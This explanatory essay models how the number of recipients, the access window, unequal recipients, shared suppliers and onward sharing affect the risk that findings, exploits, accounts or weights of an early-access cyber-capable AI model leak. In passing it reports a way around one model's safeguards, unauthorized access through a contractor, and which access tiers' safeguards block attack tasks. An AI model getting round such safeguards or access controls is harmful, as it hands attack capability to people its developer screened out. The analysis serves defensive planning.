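# How the size and diversity of an early-access group affect the risk of a leak

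## What early-access recipients receive and what can escape

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take over a machine. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses it. A patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake, but it only protects people running the software once they install it. Until then, knowledge of the flaw is dangerous, so researchers conventionally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers privately, give them time to write a patch, and publish afterwards. An embargo is an agreement to keep quiet until a set date. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the usual term as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one comes sooner.

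AI models that can search code for vulnerabilities and write exploits strain this arrangement, because attackers and defenders can both use those skills. A developer that has built such a model can keep it private, release it to everyone, or give it to chosen defenders first. Those defenders form the early-access pool. Each organization in the pool, including the staff and contractors it gives access to, is a recipient. The window is the defenders' head start. For the model, it runs from the first sharing to public release, and for a single flaw, it runs until the patch. Each additional recipient gets more code checked during the window, but also adds a place from which something can leak, meaning reach someone outside the pool.

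### Project Glasswing's size and rules

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The company held the model back from the public because it judged that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, names 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip and device makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later spoke of roughly 50 initial partners.

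The pool then quadrupled in two months. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, which added or increased representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not name them, but Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a Financial Times report that they came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and several countries in continental Europe.

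Two estimates in the June announcement pull in different directions. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so the head start had an expiry date and a small pool could be useful only briefly. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, against which 200 is very few. In October, launching a wider defensive effort, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing partners had found many flaws without yet reducing cyber risk enough. (OpenAI was running a trusted-access program of its own by June, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes.)

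Glasswing no longer stands alone. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with the Cyber Verification Program, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. That program had until then given vetted security professionals reduced safeguards on other Claude models. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, also cover Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line, and set three tiers:

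- Defense Access is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals as well as organizations can apply, and there is no default limit on users.
- Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on an organization's own systems and the writing of exploits. Only organizations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access is for authorized attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

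Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models. All tiers cover internal work by default, but using the model on a customer's behalf requires separate approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The current number of recipients is unclear. The rules cap users per organization in two of the tiers, but they don't limit the number of organizations or include a membership count. The last overall figure, from June, was about 200, and the pool is probably much larger now. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. On 30 November, the company also opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted US public-sector teams through a government cloud region (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*,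 2026).

### Four things that can escape

People use "the model leaking" to describe at least four kinds of event, which differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone can undo them.

| What escapes | Who holds it | Can the developer recall it? | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding: knowledge of a specific unpatched vulnerability | The recipient, the software's maintainers, outside firms that check reports | No | A place to attack in one program |
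| Exploit code | Whoever generated it or received it as proof | No | A working attack on that program |
| Hosted access: use of the model on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers | Approved users, through accounts and keys | Yes, by switching it off | The model's skill, against any software, until the cut-off |
| Model weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | The developer and the cloud providers that run it | No | Unmonitored use for as long as the thief likes |

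Findings are the most numerous by far. A subset of Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and Anthropic's scans of open-source software added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical severity. Often more people know of a flaw than have access to the model, so findings can leak from a firm that never used Mythos. Glasswing partners brought in third parties to sort through their results, and Anthropic had six independent research firms check what it found in open-source code.

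A person who learns of a flaw can't unlearn it, so a finding loses its value only as users install the patch, and patches have come slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger in early November. Of 5,276 distinct, validated vulnerabilities, 217 had a fix, 4,866 were known to maintainers but had no fix, and 193 were still waiting for Anthropic to report them. About 96% were therefore open. The true share is likely somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, but even if several times as many had been fixed, a thief could still use most of the list.

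Findings that a thief could use may still have little value. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analyzed 34 by 6 November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. The share that proved real was much higher in May, when the checking firms confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. A raw list of model output may thus contain many false findings. Defenders need to check it, but a thief who stole the checked list could see which entries were worth pursuing.

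Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. This is mildly reassuring at most, because those 300 were public and defenders could look them up as easily as attackers could, whereas almost nobody is defending against a secret flaw.

Exploit code saves an outsider the work of turning a flaw into an attack. In Glasswing, for example, Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since patched the flaw, and nothing else could have made a stolen copy of the exploit harmless. Turning a finding into an exploit is also getting faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to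 write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. A leaked finding is therefore almost as useful as leaked exploit code to an outsider with a comparable model, though the code is still much more useful to everyone else.

Hosted access is the only item on the list that a developer can take back. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and switched both off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The cause was a reported way around Fable's safeguards, not a leak by a Glasswing recipient, but a developer could cut off access the same way after a leak. Defenders also lost Mythos 5, and two weeks passed before the government let more than 100 US companies and institutions have it back, a number that *Anthropic's Claude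 Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) attributes to an unnamed source. The government lifted the controls more widely around 1 July, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Switching off an account doesn't remove what its user has already produced. An intruder with a week of access can collect findings and exploits against software that no recipient owns, and keep them after losing access. VKTR has pointed to a report that an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's model within days of launch. The developer therefore has to detect intruders quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. These logs create another risk, because they hold copies of recipients' findings for that month.

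A stolen account's usefulness to an attacker depends on its tier. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 cyberattack tasks on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. For users outside the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Two early-access groups of the same size can therefore carry quite different risks, depending on how many of their accounts are in the upper tiers.

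A developer can also share a model's benefits without giving access to the model itself. Since August, Anthropic's code-scanning product Claude Security has run on Mythos 5. Users receive a list of flaws in their own code with suggested fixes, but they cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access carries the greatest risk and that receiving only such outputs is much safer. That seems right for hosted access, but the arrangement protects less against leaked findings, because every new customer holds a new list of unpatched flaws and each suggested fix shows where the flaw is.

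Model weights would be the worst loss. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Someone with the weights could run the model without the blocking classifiers, identity checks or logs, and no directive could shut that copy down. But Glasswing recipients never receive the weights. They reach the model through Anthropic's service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so each additional recipient adds another set of accounts and findings but no copy of the model. The risk of a weight leak therefore depends more on how many places run the model than on how many organizations use it.

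### Routes out of the pool

An outsider can steal a user's key, or break into a recipient and copy its database of open bugs. An insider can leak information with less effort, by selling what they know or taking it to a new employer. Someone can also reveal a secret bug by accident, by filing it in a public tracker. A court or a reporting law can oblige a recipient to hand a finding to an authority that the developer never approved. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment, and the risk that someone could compel access, among the grounds for an admission decision. Finally, people disclose bugs in good faith, for instance by warning a customer before the embargo ends that its software is vulnerable.

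An outsider may also find the same flaw independently. This is called rediscovery, and it isn't a leak because no information left the early-access group. It harms users just as much, and after an attack it can be hard to tell whether the flaw was leaked or rediscovered.

All of these routes multiply with the number of organizations, but the number of people each organization lets in also matters. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members in June filled the 25 seats of Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have access. Even one of them can know a lot. Anthropic reports that one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems across 138 code repositories in twelve days. The countries involved matter too, because each has its own courts, disclosure laws and intelligence services. Security practice also differs between recipients. Anthropic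 requires controls such as multi-factor authentication in every tier and background checks in the upper two, but applicants largely attest to these controls themselves.

Every other risk grows with time. The first Glasswing partners got access about eight months before early December 2026, and each additional month gives a key more time to leak. A finding can leak as soon as it is discovered. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that had already been patched. At that point, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. Between September and November, the public ledger grew by 4,613 entries, while Poireault reports 15 new fixes over the same period.

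## The basic probability model: number of recipients and time

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a leak from the pool size is to assume that each recipient has the same chance, p, of leaking during the window, and that one recipient's leak doesn't change the chance of another's. Neither assumption holds for real organizations, because some are more careful than others and many share contractors and software.

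### From one recipient to many

With one recipient, the chance of no leak is 1 − p. With two it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), because both have to keep the secret, and with N recipients it is (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one recipient leaks. The cumulative leak risk, meaning the probability that at least one leak has happened by the end of the window, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to software makers, works through an example in *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*. It sets p at 1 in 1,000 per case, purely for illustration, and tries pools of 10, 100 and 1,000. The last row below applies the same p to the largest case CERT/CC mentions.

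| Recipients | Chance of no leak | Chance of at least one leak | Expected number of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1 |
| 1,643 | 19.3% | 80.7% | 1.6 |

The 1,643 are the vendors that CERT/CC notified about a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a lot of Java software, and CERT/CC thinks it missed some. CERT/CC's *Apache Log4j allows insecure JNDI lookups* explains that an attacker could send a specially written message that made Log4j download and run the attacker's code. Information about the flaw was on Twitter on 9 December 2021, with attack code on GitHub, according to CERT-EU's *Java Logging Package RCE Vulnerability* (2021). One of the notices to vendors, CERT/CC's *VU#930724* (2021), went out on 13 December, after the flaw was public, so 81% was never the risk of a Log4j leak. The case does show how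 many organizations a single flaw can concern.

The chance of *no* leak decays exponentially, because each added recipient multiplies it by 0.999. The risk of a leak rises almost in a straight line at first, at roughly N × p, and then levels off as it approaches 100%. CERT/CC's statement that the probability of a leak "increases exponentially" with the number of parties is therefore wrong. If it were right, adding ten recipients would always multiply the risk by the same factor. Going from 10 recipients to 20 nearly doubles the risk, but going from 100 to 110 only raises it from 9.5% to 10.4%. The first recipient adds 0.1 percentage points and the thousandth adds less than 0.04.

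Adding recipients to an already large pool does almost no extra harm only if a second leak does no harm beyond the first, which is roughly true when everyone knows the same flaw. In Glasswing, partners scan their own code, so a leak of one bank's list of flaws needn't reveal anything about another's. For such a pool, the expected number of leaks, N × p, is a better measure of harm. It keeps rising as recipients are added, and it stays correct even when leaks are not independent.

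### Adding the length of the window

A 1 in 1,000 chance per case could describe a week's embargo or a year's. To bring time in, replace p with a leak rate λ, the expected number of leaks per recipient per year. Then cut a window of T years into n short slices. In each slice a recipient leaks with a probability of about λT/n, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Multiplying together N recipients gives exp(−λNT) for no leak at all, so

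cumulative leak risk = 1 − exp(−λNT)

In the basic model, the number of recipients, N, and the length of the access window in years, T, affect the risk only through their product, N × T, which counts recipient-years. Ten recipients with access for a year make ten recipient-years, and so do 120 recipients with access for a month. Halving the window therefore reduces the risk as much as halving the number of recipients.

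Suppose CERT/CC's 1 in 1,000 refers to a 90-day embargo, which works out to a leak rate of about 0.004 per party per year. With 1,000 parties, the risk of a leak is 63%. Either shortening the embargo to 45 days or telling only 500 parties lowers it to 39%. Neither change halves the risk, because at this level the risk no longer rises in proportion to the number of parties or the length of the embargo.

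CERT/CC nevertheless calls a short embargo more reliable than limiting the number of recipients. The formula gives no reason to prefer a short embargo, but in practice a coordinator who wants every affected vendor to have a patch can't leave half of them out and can negotiate the disclosure date. CERT/CC warns against making the embargo too short, since rushed vendors may ship patches that don't fully work.

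The model also gives the number of recipient-years that a tolerable risk allows. For a 5% risk, this is 0.051 divided by λ. At a leak rate of 0.002 a year, that is 25.6 recipient-years, enough for 50 recipients for about six months or 200 for just under seven weeks. At 0.02 a year, 200 recipients would reach a 5% risk in less than five days.

### A pool that grows

Few pools keep the same size throughout. If N(t) is the number of recipients at time t, the formula becomes

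cumulative leak risk = 1 − exp(−λ ∫₀ᵀ N(t) dt)

The integral is the area under a graph of pool size against time, which equals the number of recipient-years. If the pool grows in steps, you can calculate it by multiplying each pool size by how long it lasted and adding the results.

In this illustrative example, a pool has 50 recipients for 8 weeks and then 200 for 18 weeks. The sizes and dates roughly follow Project Glasswing from its launch in April to its merger in October. The two leak rates are invented. The lower is 0.002 per recipient per year, or one leak per 500 recipient-years, and the higher is 0.02, or one per 50.

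The first phase has 50 recipients for 8 weeks, or 400 recipient-weeks, and the second has 200 recipients for 18 weeks, or 3,600. Dividing the total of 4,000 by 52 gives 76.9 recipient-years. At the lower rate, the expected number of leaks is 0.15 and the risk of at least one is about 14%. At the higher rate, the expected number is 1.5 and the risk is about 79%.

| Pool over 26 weeks (illustrative) | Recipient-years | Risk at λ = 0.002 | Risk at λ = 0.02 |
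|---|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 25.0 | 5% | 39% |
| 50, with 150 more joining evenly from week 8 to week 26 | 51.0 | 10% | 64% |
| 50 for 8 weeks, then 200 | 76.9 | 14% | 79% |
| 200 throughout | 100.0 | 18% | 86% |

The second row models a gradual intake because new Glasswing members had to meet security requirements first, so the 150 announced in June probably did not all start at once. Gradual intake reduces exposure by a third and still eventually admits everyone.

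Growth also means that halving the window lowers the risk more than halving the number of recipients, because it removes the weeks with the most recipients. The two have the same effect when the pool's size is constant. In the main example, nine-tenths of the recipient-years come after the expansion. Ending the window at 13 weeks instead of 26 leaves 26.9 recipient-years, while keeping the full 26 weeks with half as many recipients at every point leaves 38.5. At the higher leak rate, the risks are 42% and 54%, respectively.

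The choice between the two leak rates still matters more than any of these changes. The formula is uncontroversial, but finding a value for λ is hard.

### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to measure how often people give away secrets is about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed hidden, given the number of people who would have had to know. He assumed that participants generally try to keep the secret, that a single leak exposes it, and that no outsider discovers it independently. His formula for the probability L of exposure within t years is

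L = 1 − exp(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This looks like the formulas above, but N counts people instead of organizations, and p is the chance that one person leaks the secret in one year, on purpose or by accident.

To find p, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had been at least 50% likely to come out by the time it did. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

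| Secret | People counted | Years to exposure | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 244,000) |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 238,000) |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,100) |

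He then used the lowest value for everything else, which favors the conspirators. Even so, a group can have only about 2,500 members if it wants to keep its risk of a leak below 5% for five years, or about 1,260 for ten years.

The highest value of p is 60 times the lowest, so the choice of value can make the same early-access pool look either safe or reckless. If 5,000 people (200 organizations with 25 users each) have access for six months, the risk of a leak is 1% with the PRISM value and about 46% with the FBI value, assuming p is a constant rate.

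### The published correction

Grimes also modeled groups that shrink as their members die, but he put the changing number N(t) into a formula that is valid only for a constant one. As a result, some of his curves rose and then fell. In one, for 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, the probability that the secret is out peaks at 12% after 14 years and then declines. This is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. nmrqip (2016) pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader comment posted on the journal's website three days after publication.

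Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with the integral given above for growing pools. With the integral, the 5,000-person curve reaches about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%. His main results didn't change because they all assumed groups of constant size. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, accepted the correction but saw little value in what remained, a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions plugged in.

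According to Robbins, Grimes calculated the risk at each date as if the group had been its current size from the start. This understates the risk for a shrinking group and overstates it for a growing one. In the illustrative pool, the same mistake would mean multiplying the final 200 recipients by the full 26 weeks, which gives 100 recipient-years instead of 76.9 and a risk of 86% instead of 79%.

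### A yearly probability is not a rate

The correction didn't fix another problem. Grimes uses φ, the probability of at least one leak in a year, where the formula needs a rate, the expected number of leaks per year. Because φ can't exceed 1, the model allows at most one expected leak a year, however many people are involved, and no group can reach a 95% risk of exposure in less than three years.

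In Grimes's results, the cancer-cure secret, with 714,000 people, takes 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, and the Moon-landing secret, with 411,000, takes 3.68 years. Multiplying the same p by the number of people gives the proper rate, and the times become 1.0 and 1.8 years. For ten million people, Grimes's formula still gives three years, while the proper one gives less than four weeks.

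*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) nearly removes the limit, apparently by accident. It divides p by 52 and works in weeks, because COVID-19 was then only about a year old. Over a week φ is small, so the probability of a leak is close to the rate. For the 2.1 million employees of ten telecoms companies, the probability of a leak reaches 95% in 20 weeks, whereas the yearly version gives three years for the same people with the same discretion. A sound model gives the same answer in any unit of time, in this case about 18 weeks.

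(The 2021 paper also has a good example of growth. Grimes estimated that public health bodies alone would take 740 weeks to reach 95%. When he added researchers, whose number rose with the count of published COVID-19 papers, the time fell to 97 weeks.)

The limit has little effect for a small group with a low p, and it changes the three calibration values by only a few percent. But for a pool like the one in the illustrative example, with 200 recipients over half a year at a leak rate of 0.02, Grimes's yearly formula gives a risk of 39%, when the correct figure is 86%. Replacing φ with N × λ corrects the formula for early-access programs.

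### Calibrating on secrets that came out

A flawed formula is easy to repair. The data are a bigger difficulty, and there Grimes's critics disagree with him about almost every number.

Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, but Robbins thinks the true number might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p is a hundred times higher than Grimes's figure. Grimes said he overcounted deliberately, because a large N gives a low p and so favors the conspirators. That is a cautious choice for arguing that big secrets come out, but it gives a developer deciding whether a pool is safe an estimate at the optimistic end of the range.

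The durations are also open to dispute. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study only from 1947, reasoning that it was not unethical until an effective treatment existed. The deception began in 1932, and counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee value from 4.2 to 2.6 per million, below that of PRISM. Even if the headcount and start date were certain, a leak rate could not be estimated precisely from a single exposure. By the usual 95% standard, one leak after six years is compatible with rates from one every 240 years to one every 20 months.

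It is also unclear what the three cases measure. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that none of them fits the model, because the people who revealed them were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed bad work at the FBI's laboratory that he had found by checking it. Hagen accepts part of Grimes's reply, that all three people worked for the institutions concerned. For early-access pools, the people counted in N must be the people whose leaks are counted, so a p calculated from all of an institution's employees doesn't apply to a list of approved users.

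Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough also fails for his own main example. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the NSA's access to its data in 2006, and that two NSA employees also came forward. Little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Grimes was therefore measuring how often the public comes to accept a secret as true, which is rarer than a leak. An attacker who hears of a software flaw, however, can test it and doesn't need anyone else to believe it exists, so Grimes's values are probably too low for early-access pools for this reason too.

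Selection bias pushes the estimate of p the other way, because all three secrets came out and nobody can list the ones that didn't. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that adding more exposed cases would not help, since secrets that survive may do so because their keepers choose confidants more carefully or punish leaks more harshly. Grimes concedes that this might bias p upward, but he thinks his other cautious choices outweigh it.

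The bias can be large even when all secrets are equally well kept. If 100 secrets each have a 1% chance of coming out in any year, about 18 will come out within 20 years, after an average of 9.7 years. Someone who sees only those 18 and applies Grimes's method to a typical one will estimate a rate of about 7% a year, seven times too high. Dividing the 18 exposures by the combined time that all 100 stayed secret during the 20 years, about 1,800 years, gives the correct rate of 1% a year.

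Ross also objects to the constant rate. A person who has kept a secret for years is more likely to go on keeping it, so the years are not independent. The integral can account for this if λ varies with time, but halving the window then no longer has the same effect as halving the pool. If most leaks happen in the first weeks, while recipients are still learning the rules, ending the window early prevents few of them, whereas shrinking the pool still reduces leaks proportionally.

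### Counting the quiet years

Biosafety researchers have a version of the same problem, and they have data on laboratories where nothing went wrong. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used US government records of four undetected or unreported infections among laboratory workers from 2004 to 2010. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated over those seven years, making 2,044 lab-years, the equivalent of recipient-years. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For 10 laboratories working for 10 years, the risk of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18%. (A later count in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* found 14 laboratories doing this kind of influenza research in 2017, which would make it 24%.)

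The 0.2% figure is about germs, so its match with the lower leak rate in the illustrative example is a coincidence. The same method can be applied to leaks of secrets, using a count of leaks and a count of all recipient-years, including those without a leak.

Even with better data, estimates still varied widely. With only four events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.5%. Klotz and Sylvester also tried a worst case of 2.4% a year, from a government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas, which raises their 18% to 91%. The same department later revised its estimate for that laboratory from a 70% chance of an escape over 50 years to 0.11%, which lowers the yearly rate by a factor of about a thousand. A committee of the National Research Council called the new figure overly optimistic.

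*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, reports an even wider disagreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. A developer that screens its recipients could similarly argue that ordinary leak records don't apply to them, and the formula would then give a very small risk based on that confidence.

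A developer needs a long time to estimate its leak rate from its own record. Suppose the illustrative pool had no leaks in half a year, or 76.9 recipient-years. The chance of that would be 21% at a rate of 0.02 leaks per recipient-year, and 5% at a rate of 0.039. The record therefore can't rule out the higher of the two rates, even if the developer could be certain it had noticed every leak.

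## Unequal recipients, shared weak points and onward sharing

The basic model assumes that recipients are equally likely to leak, that they act independently, that the developer knows their chance of leaking, and that nobody passes the material on. Real pools break all of these assumptions, so the model can overstate the risk in some cases and understate it in others.

### Unequal recipients

If recipient i leaks with probability pᵢ, the chance of no leak is the product of the individual chances of keeping quiet:

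cumulative leak risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

The choice of recipients can affect the risk of a leak more than their number does. Suppose 199 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking during the window, and a 200th, careless recipient has a 20% chance. The risk of at least one leak is about 34%. Removing the careless recipient lowers it to about 18%. Cutting the pool in half at random would lower the average risk by about as much, because half the time the cut would remove the careless recipient, but it would leave 100 defenders instead of 199. If the careless recipient stays, the risk can't fall below 20%, however many others the developer removes.

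The basic formula still works with leak rates if λ is the average across all recipients. But a developer that examined a few typical recipients would underestimate that average. In this example, a typical recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking, while the average is 0.2%.

The average recipient's chance of leaking may also rise as a pool grows. CERT/CC warns that a broader audience is more likely to include parties that aren't used to embargoes or have other priorities. If the first 50 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the next 150 each have a 0.5% chance, expansion raises the overall risk of a leak from 5% to 55%. Applying the first 50's rate to all 200 would have predicted 18%. The earliest recipients aren't necessarily the safest, though. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies, which have more employees who could leak.

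### Uncertainty that all recipients share

With 1,000 recipients and a p of exactly 0.1%, the risk is 63%. Suppose instead that p is either 0 or 0.2% for everyone, with equal probability, perhaps because nobody knows whether the developer's security rules work. The risk is then either zero or 86%, which averages to about 43%, even though the average p is still 0.1%.

This happens only when the uncertainty applies to all recipients at once. If 500 recipients had no chance of leaking and the other 500 each had a 0.2% chance, the risk of a leak would again be 63%.

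The lower figure is not very reassuring. The expected number of leaks is one in either case, but shared uncertainty raises the chance of three or more leaks to 16%, compared with 8% when p is exactly 0.1%.

For the illustrative pool with 76.9 recipient-years, the risk is 14% at the lower leak rate and 79% at the higher. If both rates are equally likely, the risk is 46%. Using the average rate in the formula overstates it at 57%. Grimes's calibration values, which differ 60-fold, create the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows which of them, if any, suits a modern early-access pool.

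One advantage of a shared rate is that each recipient's behavior is evidence about the others. If the illustrative pool gets through its half-year without a leak, the probability that the lower rate is the true one rises from 50% to 80%, assuming the developer would have noticed a leak. A small pilot is much less informative. With ten recipients, the same result would raise the probability only to 52%.

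### Leaks through a shared weak point

Several recipients may use the same contractor, bug tracker or file-transfer service. An intruder who breaks into it can get material from all of them, which makes it a common-cause leak. If c is the probability of such a leak during the window, then

cumulative leak risk = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^N

The new term doesn't depend on N. The table uses p = 0.1% and an invented value of 5% for c.

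| Recipients | Risk from individual leaks only | Risk with a 5% common-cause leak added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% |

The shared service accounts for most of the risk of a leak in the pool of ten, and removing more recipients would reduce that risk very little. The service barely changes the chance of a leak in the pool of 1,000.

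A shared service can greatly increase the damage from leaks. Suppose that 200 recipients each hold a different list of findings, and that leaks by individual recipients expose an average of 0.2 lists in total. If the service stores all 200 lists and has a 5% chance of leaking them all, it adds an average of 10 more.

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same problem, because a backup pump is useless if whatever stops the main pump also stops the backup. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that might fail together because they are alike in, for example, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A developer could group its recipients by the suppliers they share, including contractors, since someone reportedly got into Mythos Preview through a contractor.

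Engineers often use a beta-factor model, which keeps each component's total failure rate fixed and assigns a fraction β of it to shared causes. With 200 recipients, a p of 0.1% and a β of 10%, the risk of any leak falls slightly, from 18.1% to 16.5%, because the shared part of each recipient's risk becomes a single risk instead of 200 separate ones. However, there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything at once. The change is still an improvement if all the recipients know the same flaw.

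Treating c as constant is also optimistic, because new recipients may bring new shared suppliers, and a service becomes a more attractive target as more recipients use it.

### Onward sharing

Recipients also pass material on. Glasswing partners originally asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them, and Anthropic wrote it into their agreements. In May 2026 Anthropic began telling them they could share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the permitted audience includes other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, subject to responsible-disclosure norms. Anthropic approves of such sharing in general but doesn't choose who receives the material.

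Suppose each holder of a finding tells r new people or organizations on average. N recipients tell N × r others, who tell N × r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total approaches

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, 200 recipients tell 100 others, who tell 50, who tell 25, and so on, so the total number of holders approaches 400, twice the original group.

Strictly, every such transfer to an outsider is a leak. Most do no harm unless someone further along the chain lets the finding reach an attacker, so in the next table p is the chance that a holder lets this happen, set at 0.1% throughout.

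| r | Expected holders, starting from 200 | Risk that the finding reaches an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 267 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 86% |

The table assumes that outsiders are as careful as the recipients the developer screened. If each of the 200 extra holders at r = 0.5 instead has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the risk of at least one leak is 70%.

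Small changes in r matter most when r is high. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total number of holders, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 removes only a sixth. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the finding spreads until the embargo ends or everyone interested has heard. Each round of sharing also takes time. At r = 0.5, there are 300 holders after one round and 350 after two, so a short embargo may end before the later rounds happen. The basic model does not include this reason to prefer short embargoes.

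Onward sharing needn't be indiscreet. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes how a fix for a library in the Android phone system might go from the library's developer to Google, then to phone makers, then to network carriers, each of which has work to do before users are safe. In such a chain r is large at the top and zero at the bottom, so it is better to count the steps separately. If a library developer warns 20 product makers and each warns five customers, the number of holders grows from one to 121.

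### Well-meant disclosure

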